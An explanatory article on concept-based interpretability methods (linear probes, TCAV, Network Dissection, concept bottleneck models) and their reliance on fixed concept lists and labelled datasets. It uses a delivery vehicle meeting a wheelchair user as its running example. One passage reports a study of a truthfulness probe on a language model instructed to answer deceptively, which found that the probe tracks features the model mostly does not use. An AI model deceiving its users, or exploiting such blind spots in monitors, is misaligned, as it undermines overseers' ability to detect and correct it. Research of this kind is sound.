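# Can predefined concept labels and labelled datasets explain AI behaviour in open-ended use?

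## What does it mean to explain an AI system with a fixed list of concepts?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI system and why the system produces the outputs it does. The field exists because most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Nobody can read these numbers the way a programmer reads code. One widely used approach, concept-based explanation, describes the system in ordinary words. A researcher lists properties such as "striped", "sarcastic" or "contains a bicycle", then measures how each one relates to the system's internal numbers or to its output.

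People usually choose the list of concepts and the labelled examples that go with it before they compute any explanation. A system in open-ended use, such as on a public road or in conversation with strangers, encounters things that neither the list nor the examples cover.

### A street scene and a list of objects

Suppose a delivery vehicle uses a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs either "stop" or "proceed". The network processes the image in stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers called the activation. An engineer wants to explain the outputs in terms of objects in the street. Each object she picks is a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and that serves as a unit of explanation. Her list contains "person", "bicycle", "chair" and about forty other everyday things, but not "wheelchair".

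She also needs a concept dataset, here a few thousand street photographs in which annotators have marked the listed objects. (Papers on image models often call this a probe dataset or probing dataset.) She can then train a linear probe for each concept, which is a simple classifier that takes the network's activation and predicts the annotators' label. For any new image, the probes give her a score for each concept.

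Suppose a man in a wheelchair crosses the road and the vehicle stops. The explanation might be "person" 0.9, "chair" 0.6 and "bicycle" 0.4 (invented numbers), the last because of the spoked wheels. These scores aren't exactly wrong, but the method cannot output "wheelchair", and two quite different networks could produce them. One has a distinct internal pattern for wheelchairs, and that pattern triggers the stop. The other responds to the man as it would to any pedestrian. To predict what the vehicle will do when an empty wheelchair rolls into the road, an engineer has to know which network it uses.

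Real datasets have had the same gap as her list. *X-World* (2021), which introduces a simulation environment for testing vision systems on pedestrians with mobility aids, reports that no large standard vision benchmark at the time included tasks about people with disabilities. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a Polytechnique Montréal dataset of mobility aids, reports that public datasets still sorted road users into broad groups such as pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks, and that few separated out people with wheelchairs, walkers or canes.

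Some explanation methods need an annotator to outline every listed object in every image. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* that this work is expensive and prone to inconsistency, so researchers share a small number of existing datasets. Annotators can also disagree about finer categories. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) compares classifiers that sort wheelchairs into manual and powered ones. Two annotators agreed well but not perfectly on a sample of 102 images (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). The researchers also had to drop 75 test images taken from *PMMA* because the label "powered" contradicted that dataset's description of its wheelchairs as self-propelled.

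Text has equivalents, such as beer and hotel reviews in which people have marked opinions on particular aspects. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), these datasets suit controlled experiments but heavily restrict the vocabulary and leave out any concept that is not obvious to a human observer. Probes are restricted in the same way because each one needs a property to predict. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the technique, describes them as useful mainly when the researcher already has expectations about which properties matter.

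### Three claims that look alike

Suppose the engineer's explanation of "stop" mentions "bicycle". She may mean only that the concept correlates with the output, so that across the labelled photographs the network outputs "stop" more often when a bicycle is present (p(stop | bicycle) > p(stop)). She can establish this from labelled images and a record of the outputs, without looking inside the network. But this doesn't explain the correlation. Bicycles tend to come with riders, and the riders may account for all of it. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give the example of a bird classifier whose concept "has red plumage" is active on every picture of a cardinal, while "has crest" drives the prediction. Likewise, a self-driving system might activate a "passenger pickup" concept that has no effect on what the car does.

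She may instead mean that the network represents bicycles, which is a claim about its activations. The usual evidence is a probe that predicts the label well on images it was not fitted to. High accuracy alone is not quite enough, because a flexible probe can pick up accidental patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels as a control task. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success comes from the activations and how much from its own capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Low accuracy does little to show that the network doesn't represent bicycles, since a more expressive probe might have found the property.

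Networks pick up information incidentally, so even a well-controlled probe can recover a property that the network doesn't use. In a synthetic experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a probe recovered a property from a language network with accuracy well above chance, although the property varied at random and was irrelevant to the network's task.

Philosophers tend to require more before they say that a system "represents" something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can at least in principle misrepresent the property. Harding includes the third criterion because she wants representations to explain failures as well as successes. If the activation for the man in the wheelchair led the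 rest of the network to process him as a bicycle, that misrepresentation would help explain a bad output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general. The dispute is unsettled. When weighing evidence, it is easier to use "represents" to mean only that a simple probe can recover the information, and to treat whether the system uses that information as a separate question.

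The engineer has to intervene to show that the network uses the bicycle concept. She can remove the component of the activation that her probe uses to detect "bicycle", let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes from "stop" to "proceed". Or she can copy that component from the activation for an image with a bicycle into the activation for an image without one.

A probe can detect information that the model mostly does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, though from only one probe on one model. The researchers studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild activations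 from a few active entries of a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Deleting features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, while deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random sets 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than deleting the shared ones did.

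The standard test deletes the single direction in activation space that the probe found. If the output doesn't change, that does not show that the network ignores the concept, because the information can remain in other directions. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a fresh probe trained on the activations after such a deletion recovered the original accuracy, which in one small transformer was 1.000 both before and after.

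Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Their running example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded there, but the researchers do not think this is enough to say that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the change has an effect under the tested conditions, but that effect may not extend to new attacks. A further question is whether a particular edit would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt. An accident investigator asks this kind of question about one particular crossing, and average effects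 over a test set do not answer it.

Papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs like "encodes". They attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings. Some uses don't need the strongest claim. Barez and colleagues regard probes as suitable for early detection and triage, which only require a warning sign to be present in the activations. But a detector's output does not establish the reason for the behaviour.

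### The closed world

All of this evidence, including the interventions, concerns concepts that somebody thought to list. Concluding that these concepts explain the system's behaviour requires the closed-world assumption that everything relevant when the system is used already has a category in the labelled data.

The term was in use before it was applied to explanations. For classifiers, *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines it as Y_test = Y_train, meaning that the classes in testing are the same as those in training. In an open world, the training classes are only a subset of the classes that appear. A standard classifier handles the extra classes badly because its last step converts the raw score z_c for each known class c into a probability, exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all known classes j. The probabilities of the known classes therefore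 always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from the known classes while also detecting inputs that belong to none of them. A basic method is to reject any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. In a driving example from Zhu and colleagues, a car meets a deer or a hole in the road that is absent from its training classes, and low confidence should trigger an alarm and a predefined safe action such as slowing down. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the aim as a model that can in effect answer "I don't know", and notes that most models in practical use lack this ability. Confidence is unreliable for this purpose because models make very confident predictions on some unfamiliar inputs. The wheelchair benchmark paper warns of this problem for mobility aids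 outside its classes and leaves open-set detection to future work. Unknown inputs that resemble known classes are particularly hard to reject, and a person in a wheelchair resembles both a person and a chair.

La Rosa and Gilpin apply the closed-world assumption to explanation methods. In the family they study, a computer searches for the logical combination of listed concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", whose locations in the images best match the places where a neuron is active. The search returns the best combination available, even if the match is poor. A poor match is also hard to recognise from its score, because scores are low on average. With human annotations, the average overlap across 512 neurons of one network was 0.22 for the weakest range of activations and 0.07 for the strongest, where 1 is a perfect match. A neuron that responded to wheelchairs could therefore receive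 the label "chair OR bicycle" with an unremarkable score.

Open-set recognition would not solve this problem, because it flags inputs that are unfamiliar to the network, whereas the engineer's description of the network is missing a property. The vehicle's network may have trained on thousands of wheelchairs and handle them well, even if her list omits them. The gap is wider for a language model, which has learned from an enormous range of text and can write about nearly anything, while a study's concept list may have a dozen entries.

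### How use can outrun the labels

A listed concept can appear in an unfamiliar form. "Person" is on the engineer's list, but her photographs may show only people who walk or stand. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this kind of shift with photographs and drawings of dogs. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), describes a much more dangerous example. A researcher tested a driving model on images of a friend who pushes herself backward in her wheelchair with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed, which would have meant hitting her. This is an anecdote about an unnamed system, but *WheelPose* (2024) reports related findings. A standard model for estimating body posture tended to mistake the wheelchair for the user's missing legs, and it missed some wheelchair users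 altogether. A probe for "person" trained only on standing figures could fail on such images in the same way.

Concepts may also look the same as they did in the labelled data but relate differently to the behaviour. Suppose nearly every bicycle in the labelled photographs has a rider, and the vehicle usually stops when the "bicycle" score is high. The vehicle then passes a station forecourt with two hundred parked bicycles and drives on. Every "bicycle" score is correct, but the explanation that bicycles make the vehicle stop is wrong. The labelled photographs could not have exposed the error, because they include too few bicycles without riders. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about text, where nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without examples in which only one of them changes.

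Finally, the behaviour can depend on a concept missing from the list, such as when a distinct internal pattern for wheelchairs triggers the stop. Some researchers explicitly assume that their lists have no such gaps. Rountree and colleagues, whose training method ties each concept's effect to the output, assume that their list captures the key factors behind the model's outputs. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the listed concepts and then computes its output from those predictions, so a missing concept can at least be detected if accuracy falls. The engineer's network does not use her list to compute its output, so it works the same way whatever she leaves out.

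A missing concept is the hardest of these mismatches to notice using only the list. The engineer can collect pictures of unusual pedestrians or parked bicycles and see a listed score or relationship fail, but she has no "wheelchair" score to check. The explanation can also look complete, because it can attribute the stop to "person" and "chair", which appear with the wheelchair in the image.

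## How do labelled examples become an explanation?

The engineer scored her photographs with linear probes, one of four methods from 2016 to 2020 that researchers still build on. All four need examples that people have sorted by concept. A linear probe checks whether a layer's activation carries information about a concept. TCAV measures how the output responds when the activation shifts towards the concept, and Network Dissection matches concepts to single neurons. A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built into it. Because these methods compute different things, they go wrong in different ways when "wheelchair" is missing from the list of concepts.

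### Reading a layer with a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. A probe takes a reading at one layer without changing the model. For layer k it computes

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

where h_k is the layer's activation, W is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b contains one further number for each label. The expression W h_k + b gives every label a raw score, and softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, so that the correct labels receive as much probability as possible. This is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

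Alain and Bengio predicted the network's own output classes, but the same procedure works for other labels. The engineer's concepts can occur together in one photograph, so she would fit a separate yes-or-no probe for each concept c:

p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_c · h + b_c)))

Here w_c is the list of weights for the concept. The dot product w_c · h multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the activation h and adds up the results. A large positive total gives a score near 1, and a large negative total gives a score near 0.

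A probe can be more accurate at a later layer of a network even though that layer holds no more information than the earlier ones. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error in predicting the class fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Each block computes its activation from what the earlier ones pass on, so it can't add information about the class. The error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract.

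Some of that improvement doesn't require training. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network whose weights were still random, using images of handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. So a "bicycle" probe with 98% accuracy does not by itself show that training gave the network a concept of bicycles. In addition to the control with random labels, the engineer could fit the same probe to an untrained copy of her network and compare the results.

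If no listed concept fits an image, a probe still returns an ordinary-looking score. The softmax version has to divide all its probability among the listed labels. Separate yes-or-no probes might all give low scores, which would hint that no label fits, but they are not guaranteed to. Each of them reduces the whole activation to a single number, w_c · h + b_c, so two activations with the same value get the same score however much they differ otherwise. For example, if a wheelchair and a half-hidden kitchen chair both get 0.6 from the "chair" probe, we cannot tell them apart from that score.

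### Measuring sensitivity with TCAV

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary between examples with the concept and examples without it, and points towards those with it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) use this direction to study the model's output, with a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

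To test "bicycle", the engineer collects photographs of bicycles and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier that separates them. The perpendicular direction, scaled to length one, is the concept vector v. She then takes photographs from the class "stop" and computes for each photograph x

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

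where f(x) is the activation at the chosen layer and h is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the raw score for "stop". The gradient ∇h lists how fast the "stop" score rises as each entry of the activation increases. S(x) is therefore the rate at which the score changes when the activation moves a tiny step along v. Suppose the activation has only two entries, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S(x) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "bicycle" raises the score for "stop".

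The final result is the share of the photographs in the class for which this number is positive:

TCAV score = (number of photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs)

If S(x) is positive for 166 of 200 "stop" photographs, the score is 0.83. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a derivative of 0.0001 contributes as much as one of 4, and a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that bicycles account for 83% of the decision. Kim and colleagues note that one could use their sizes as well. The derivative also describes only an infinitesimal change in the activation, so it is weaker evidence that the concept affects the output than removing the concept's component from the activation and observing a different output.

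Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and test statistically whether the scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", and the test correctly discarded that result.

The researchers also tested TCAV where they knew roughly which information the network used. They wrote captions such as "cab" into photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how reliable the captions were. A network that relied on the captions would do badly on photographs without them, so its accuracy on those photographs indicated how much it relied on captions. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched this measure for both classes they report, cabs and cucumbers.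 This is a good result, but the researchers had designed the images so that these were the two relevant concepts, and they tested both.

TCAV can test concepts that are not among the network's own classes. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered for the class "dumbbell". In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm had a relatively high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. This was consistent with the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor consulted for the study wanted to reduce the concept's influence on the mild grade.

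But TCAV only scores concepts that someone has thought to test, and Kim and colleagues accept that no interpretation of this kind can cover every human concept. The scores aren't shares of a total, so the engineer can't tell from them whether a concept is missing. "Person", "chair" and "bicycle" could all score above 0.8 while an untested concept matters more than any of them. Some related methods do measure what their concepts leave out. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes one, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which reconstructs the class prediction from a weighted sum of concepts and reports how much the sum fails to capture.

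A missing concept can also inflate the score of a listed one. Kim and colleagues observe that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from perpendicular. Suppose the "stop" score depends only on a wheelchair direction u of length one, with gradient 3u everywhere, and the vector for "chair" lies at 60 degrees to u. The dot product of the two directions is 0.5, so S(x) is 1.5 for every photograph and "chair" gets the maximum score of 1.0. An angle of 89 degrees would produce the same score, because only the sign of S(x) counts. Repeating the fit 500 times won't help if the chair vectors are consistently less than 90 degrees from u. Kim and colleagues offer a finer comparison that separates examples of one concept from examples of a related one, but the engineer could use it here only if she already had pictures of wheelchairs.

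### Naming a neuron with Network Dissection

Probes and TCAV work on a whole layer, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels each neuron, or unit, of a convolutional image network. Each unit applies the same calculation at every position in the image, so its output for a photograph is a coarse grid of numbers, called the activation map. If the high values in this grid tend to lie where annotators have outlined chairs, the unit gets the label "chair".

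The method therefore needs far more detailed labels than a probe does. Bau and colleagues combined several existing datasets into one named Broden, which covers 584 objects, 468 kinds of scene, 234 object parts, and smaller numbers of materials, textures and colours. Most of its examples have labels for individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

The program first runs every image x through the network and records the activation map of unit k. It then finds the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, or P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005, where a_k is the unit's activation at a position. Next it enlarges each map to the size of the annotations and marks the pixels at or above the threshold. These pixels form the mask M_k(x). The annotators' outline of concept c in the same image is another mask, L_c(x). The program compares the two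 using intersection over union:

IoU_k,c = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Both counts cover all images in the dataset that have at least one label of the same category as c. Bau and colleagues treat a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the highest-scoring one.

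A neuron that responds to wheelchairs can be labelled "chair" if the dataset contains wheelchairs but has no label for them. Suppose the neuron is above its threshold on 100 pixels in total, and annotators have marked 100 pixels as "chair", including the seats of a few wheelchairs. If 20 pixels are in both sets, the union contains 100 + 100 − 20 = 180 pixels, so the score is 20/180 ≈ 0.11. If no other concept scores higher, the neuron gets the label "chair", although annotators did not mark 80 of its 100 active pixels as "chair". A "wheelchair" label that covered 100 pixels and shared 90 with the neuron would have scored 90/110 ≈ 0.82.

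A reader who saw only the label and the 0.11 would have little reason for suspicion, because low scores are normal for this method. The averages from La Rosa and Gilpin showed this, and the project's web page, by Bau and colleagues, displays units with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train" whose scores range from 0.087 to 0.293. Scores are low partly because the threshold leaves each unit active on only about 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels, the score cannot exceed about 0.5/2 = 0.25, even when every active pixel lies inside the concept's outline. A low score can therefore come from a correct label for something common or a wrong label for something rare. Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off did not change how networks ranked. That supports using the cut-off to compare networks, but it is little evidence about whether a particular neuron's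 label is right.

Network Dissection warns that a unit which matches a concept absent from Broden will score poorly. If its overlap with every listed concept scores below 0.04, it gets no label and counts as uninterpretable. Otherwise, it gets the label of the concept that overlaps most. Milder mismatches occur in real units. Human annotators described one unit as a detector of horizontal lines, but the program labelled it "crosswalk". They said another responded to windows, but the program labelled it "chequered". Neither label is absurd, but "chequered" would lead an engineer to expect a response to chessboards.

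Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels described the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages include only units that people could interpret. The researchers attribute the poor first-layer result to the concept list, because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there.

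A neuron without a label is also poor evidence that the network lacks a concept, because the concept may be spread over several neurons. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserved all the information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual neurons therefore align with human concepts much better than random mixtures do, but a layer can hold information about a concept without any single neuron matching it. Poeta and colleagues describe a successor method, Net2Vec, which combines several neurons and identifies concepts better than single neurons do.

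### Building the list into the model

All of these methods examine a network that somebody has already trained. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the network to use the list. The model has two parts, and its prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g converts the input x into k concept scores, one for each listed concept, and f computes the output ŷ from those scores alone. Their main example grades the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also built a model that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

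Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the human concept labels from images, while f learns to predict the output from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on the scores that g actually produces, errors included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij) ]

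where x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct output and c_ij is its label for concept j. L_Y penalises errors in the output and L_C penalises errors in the concept scores. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the formula describes an ordinary network with no obligation to match the list.

This design is attractive because a person can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by inserting the dataset's own concept labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. No radiologists took part, and the researchers say more careful human studies would be needed to show that real doctors benefit.

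Correcting the concept scores can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in joint training on the x-rays, the scores matched their names less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. Naming a slot "bone spur" therefore does not guarantee that f uses its value as a measure of bone spurs. Still, the trained slots recovered the concepts better than linear probes on an ordinary network did. In the bird model, the average concept error was about 3% for the bottleneck and 9% for the probes.

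The x-ray task is unusually favourable to a fixed list, because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade. The bottleneck models did slightly better on it than an ordinary network. On birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, joint training 19.9%, and the other two versions about 24%. Both incomplete attributes and the way they were labelled may account for some of the difference. The original annotations were noisy, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, for example labelling every crow as having black wings if more than half of the crows in the data were labelled that way.

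A concept bottleneck model must base its decision on the scores for its listed concepts, even when none of them fits. Suppose the engineer rebuilds the vehicle's network this way, and the man in the wheelchair gets his earlier scores for "person", "chair" and "bicycle". A pedestrian carrying a folding chair past a bicycle rack might get the same scores. If g(x_1) = g(x_2), then f(g(x_1)) = f(g(x_2)), so the vehicle must treat both people identically, even if the man in the wheelchair needs more time to cross. The engineer cannot correct the "wheelchair" score because there isn't one. She could set "chair" to 0, but this might remove the only information about the wheelchair that f receives. In practice, the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage, so the list restricts the decision less than the formula suggests.

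The scores also have no value that means "unknown". Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still output values for it. A standard bottleneck has to output a number for every concept. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, point out that a score of zero is ambiguous, since it can mean weak evidence for the concept, evidence that it is absent, or no information either way.

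To handle incomplete lists, Koh and colleagues suggest a side channel that connects the input directly to the output. The vehicle could then respond to wheelchairs even if "wheelchair" is not on the list. But the side channel may also carry information about listed concepts. If the engineer sets "bicycle" to 0 and the vehicle still stops, information about the bicycle may have reached the output through the side channel.

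### Which of these methods remain in use?

Research on concept bottleneck models has the clearest record of growth. Of the more than 100 papers that Knab and colleagues reviewed, 2 date from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% deal only with images.

Network Dissection is now used mainly through methods that extend it. La Rosa and Gilpin still select explanations by intersection over union, but they explain lower activations as well as the highest ones. They divide each neuron's activations into five ranges and search for a combination of up to three concepts for each range. This can describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, which a single label cannot do.

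For TCAV, the evidence of current use is less direct. Poeta and colleagues trace a line of later methods from it, including Concept Activation Regions, which represents a concept by a region of activation space instead of one direction, but their survey only covers papers up to July 2023. The concept vector is used more widely than the TCAV score, because the weights of any linear probe define one. Researchers still fit such probes, including to language models, as Tiwari and colleagues did for truthfulness in 2026. Deleting a probe's direction from an activation also uses a concept vector.

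The source of the labels has changed more than the basic calculations have. Early bottleneck models relied on human annotations, and some recent ones still do. In many newer designs, a language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model, trained to match images with text, scores how well each image fits each one. Knab and colleagues caution that this may only replace dependence on annotations with dependence on those models.

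## How much does the explanation depend on the dataset chosen?

Most researchers reuse existing concept datasets because labelling is expensive. This is a problem if reasonable datasets lead to different explanations. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this, to their knowledge for the first time, and found that changing the dataset changed the explanations a great deal.

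### One classifier and two datasets

Their main experiment used a ResNet18 image classifier trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the classifier once with ADE20k, which has 19,733 images, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103. Both datasets are parts of Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection, and both have labels for objects and their parts.

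Their simplest method is a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the human concept labels. It gives each concept a weight, and a penalty on large weights removes the less useful concepts. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" when the labels came from ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" when they came from Pascal. The two explanations agreed more for some classes, such as "bedroom", where "bed" came first in both.

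Network Dissection gave 123 neurons a label from each of two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of these neurons according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Many of the others received matching or similar labels, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

Finally, they fitted two vectors for each of 32 fairly common concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08 (0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table of results). "Chair" scored 0.034, and the best match, "ceiling", scored only 0.267. Yet the vectors worked well on their own datasets, with a mean AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. AUC is the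 probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

### What a difference in base rates can do

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, or roughly 1,200 images compared with 100. In the regression, a concept keeps its weight only if it improves enough predictions to outweigh the penalty. "Dog" will seldom do that with 100 images spread over 365 scene classes, but with 1,200, even a loose association between dogs and open land may be enough. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "cornfield" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

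Rare concepts also need more data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive bounds on how far a neuron's measured match with a concept can be from its true value. If AUC is the measure, the error is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that contain the concept. For dogs, ρ(1 − ρ) is about 0.106 in Pascal and 0.005 in ADE20k. A researcher would therefore need about 21 times as many images at ADE20k's base rate to get the same guarantee.

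In Network Dissection, a concept that is rare in the dataset cannot score highly. Each neuron is active on about 0.5% of pixels, so a concept that covers only 0.01% of pixels cannot score above 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is below the cut-off of 0.04. A neuron could respond equally well to horses and pool tables and get whichever label is common enough in the dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that neurons with several meanings do not account for the result, because only 7 of the 69 neurons with very different labels scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same dataset. The scores in the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) suggest that this check is weaker than it sounds. More than half of the 69 neurons score 0.0 on ADE20k for the label that Pascal gave them. These include every neuron that Pascal labelled "bus", which ADE20k labels "autobus", so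 a zero may only mean that the dataset doesn't use that name. Some of the label pairs counted as very different also name things that often appear in the same photograph, such as "sea" and "boat" or "desk" and "TV monitor". The number of neurons with truly contradictory labels is probably below 60, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Does a different vector mean a wrong vector?

A low cosine similarity is the easiest of these results to misread. Many directions can separate the same two groups of activations, so two vectors can both classify well and still point in very different directions.

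Suppose an activation has two entries, and a chair raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The true concept direction is then (1, 0) in every dataset. In one dataset, something unrelated, such as the lighting, moves both entries in the same direction, while in another it moves them in opposite directions. A linear classifier does better if it cancels this variation. If each entry has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4 in the first dataset and −4 in the second, the best weights are proportional to (5, −4) and (5, 4). Their cosine similarity is (25 − 16)/41 ≈ 0.22, although chairs have the same effect on the network in both datasets.

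So the low similarities do not show that either set of vectors is bad at detecting chairs. They matter more when a method uses the vector as a direction, as TCAV does. Suppose the gradient of the output "stop" is (1, 2). Moving one unit along the true direction raises the score by 1. The first classifier's vector gives 5 − 8 = −3 and the second gives 5 + 8 = 13, so chairs appear to count against stopping with the first dataset and in favour of it with the second.

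In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the same problem in real networks. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could find the true direction by comparing each activation with and without the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the usual classifier weights separated the examples better, but a simpler vector, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, was closer to the true direction. In the chair example, this simpler vector would be (1, 0) for both datasets.

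Pahde and colleagues also built a dataset of cartoon birds in which a single body part defines each class, so the network has to use that part. TCAV scores from the simpler vectors showed the maximum possible sensitivity in all three networks tested, while scores from classifier weights fell below that maximum in two. The researchers still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present.

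Ramaswamy and colleagues used classifier weights as the concept vectors, so part of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal may come from the way they fitted the vectors. They compared only the vectors, not the TCAV scores the vectors would produce. Their result is a good reason to distrust a TCAV score from a single dataset, but it does not show how often the scores would change with a different dataset.

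This objection applies less to the neuron labels, because Network Dissection does not fit a direction. The neuron is the same in both cases, and a reader told that it detects pool tables will expect something different from one told that it detects horses. The objection weakens the regression results but does not overturn them. Equally accurate models can rely on different reasoning, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites work in which such models produce conflicting explanations of the same decision. Two lists of correlated concepts might therefore predict the classifier's output about equally well, and "ice rink" and "road" may each fairly summarise the images they came from. But each list would then depend on the images as well as the classifier, and an engineer with only one list can't tell which parts would change with other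 images.

### More samples from the same dataset

Later research has looked at smaller changes than a switch of dataset, such as TCAV's random choice of comparison images. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models were consistent with this result.

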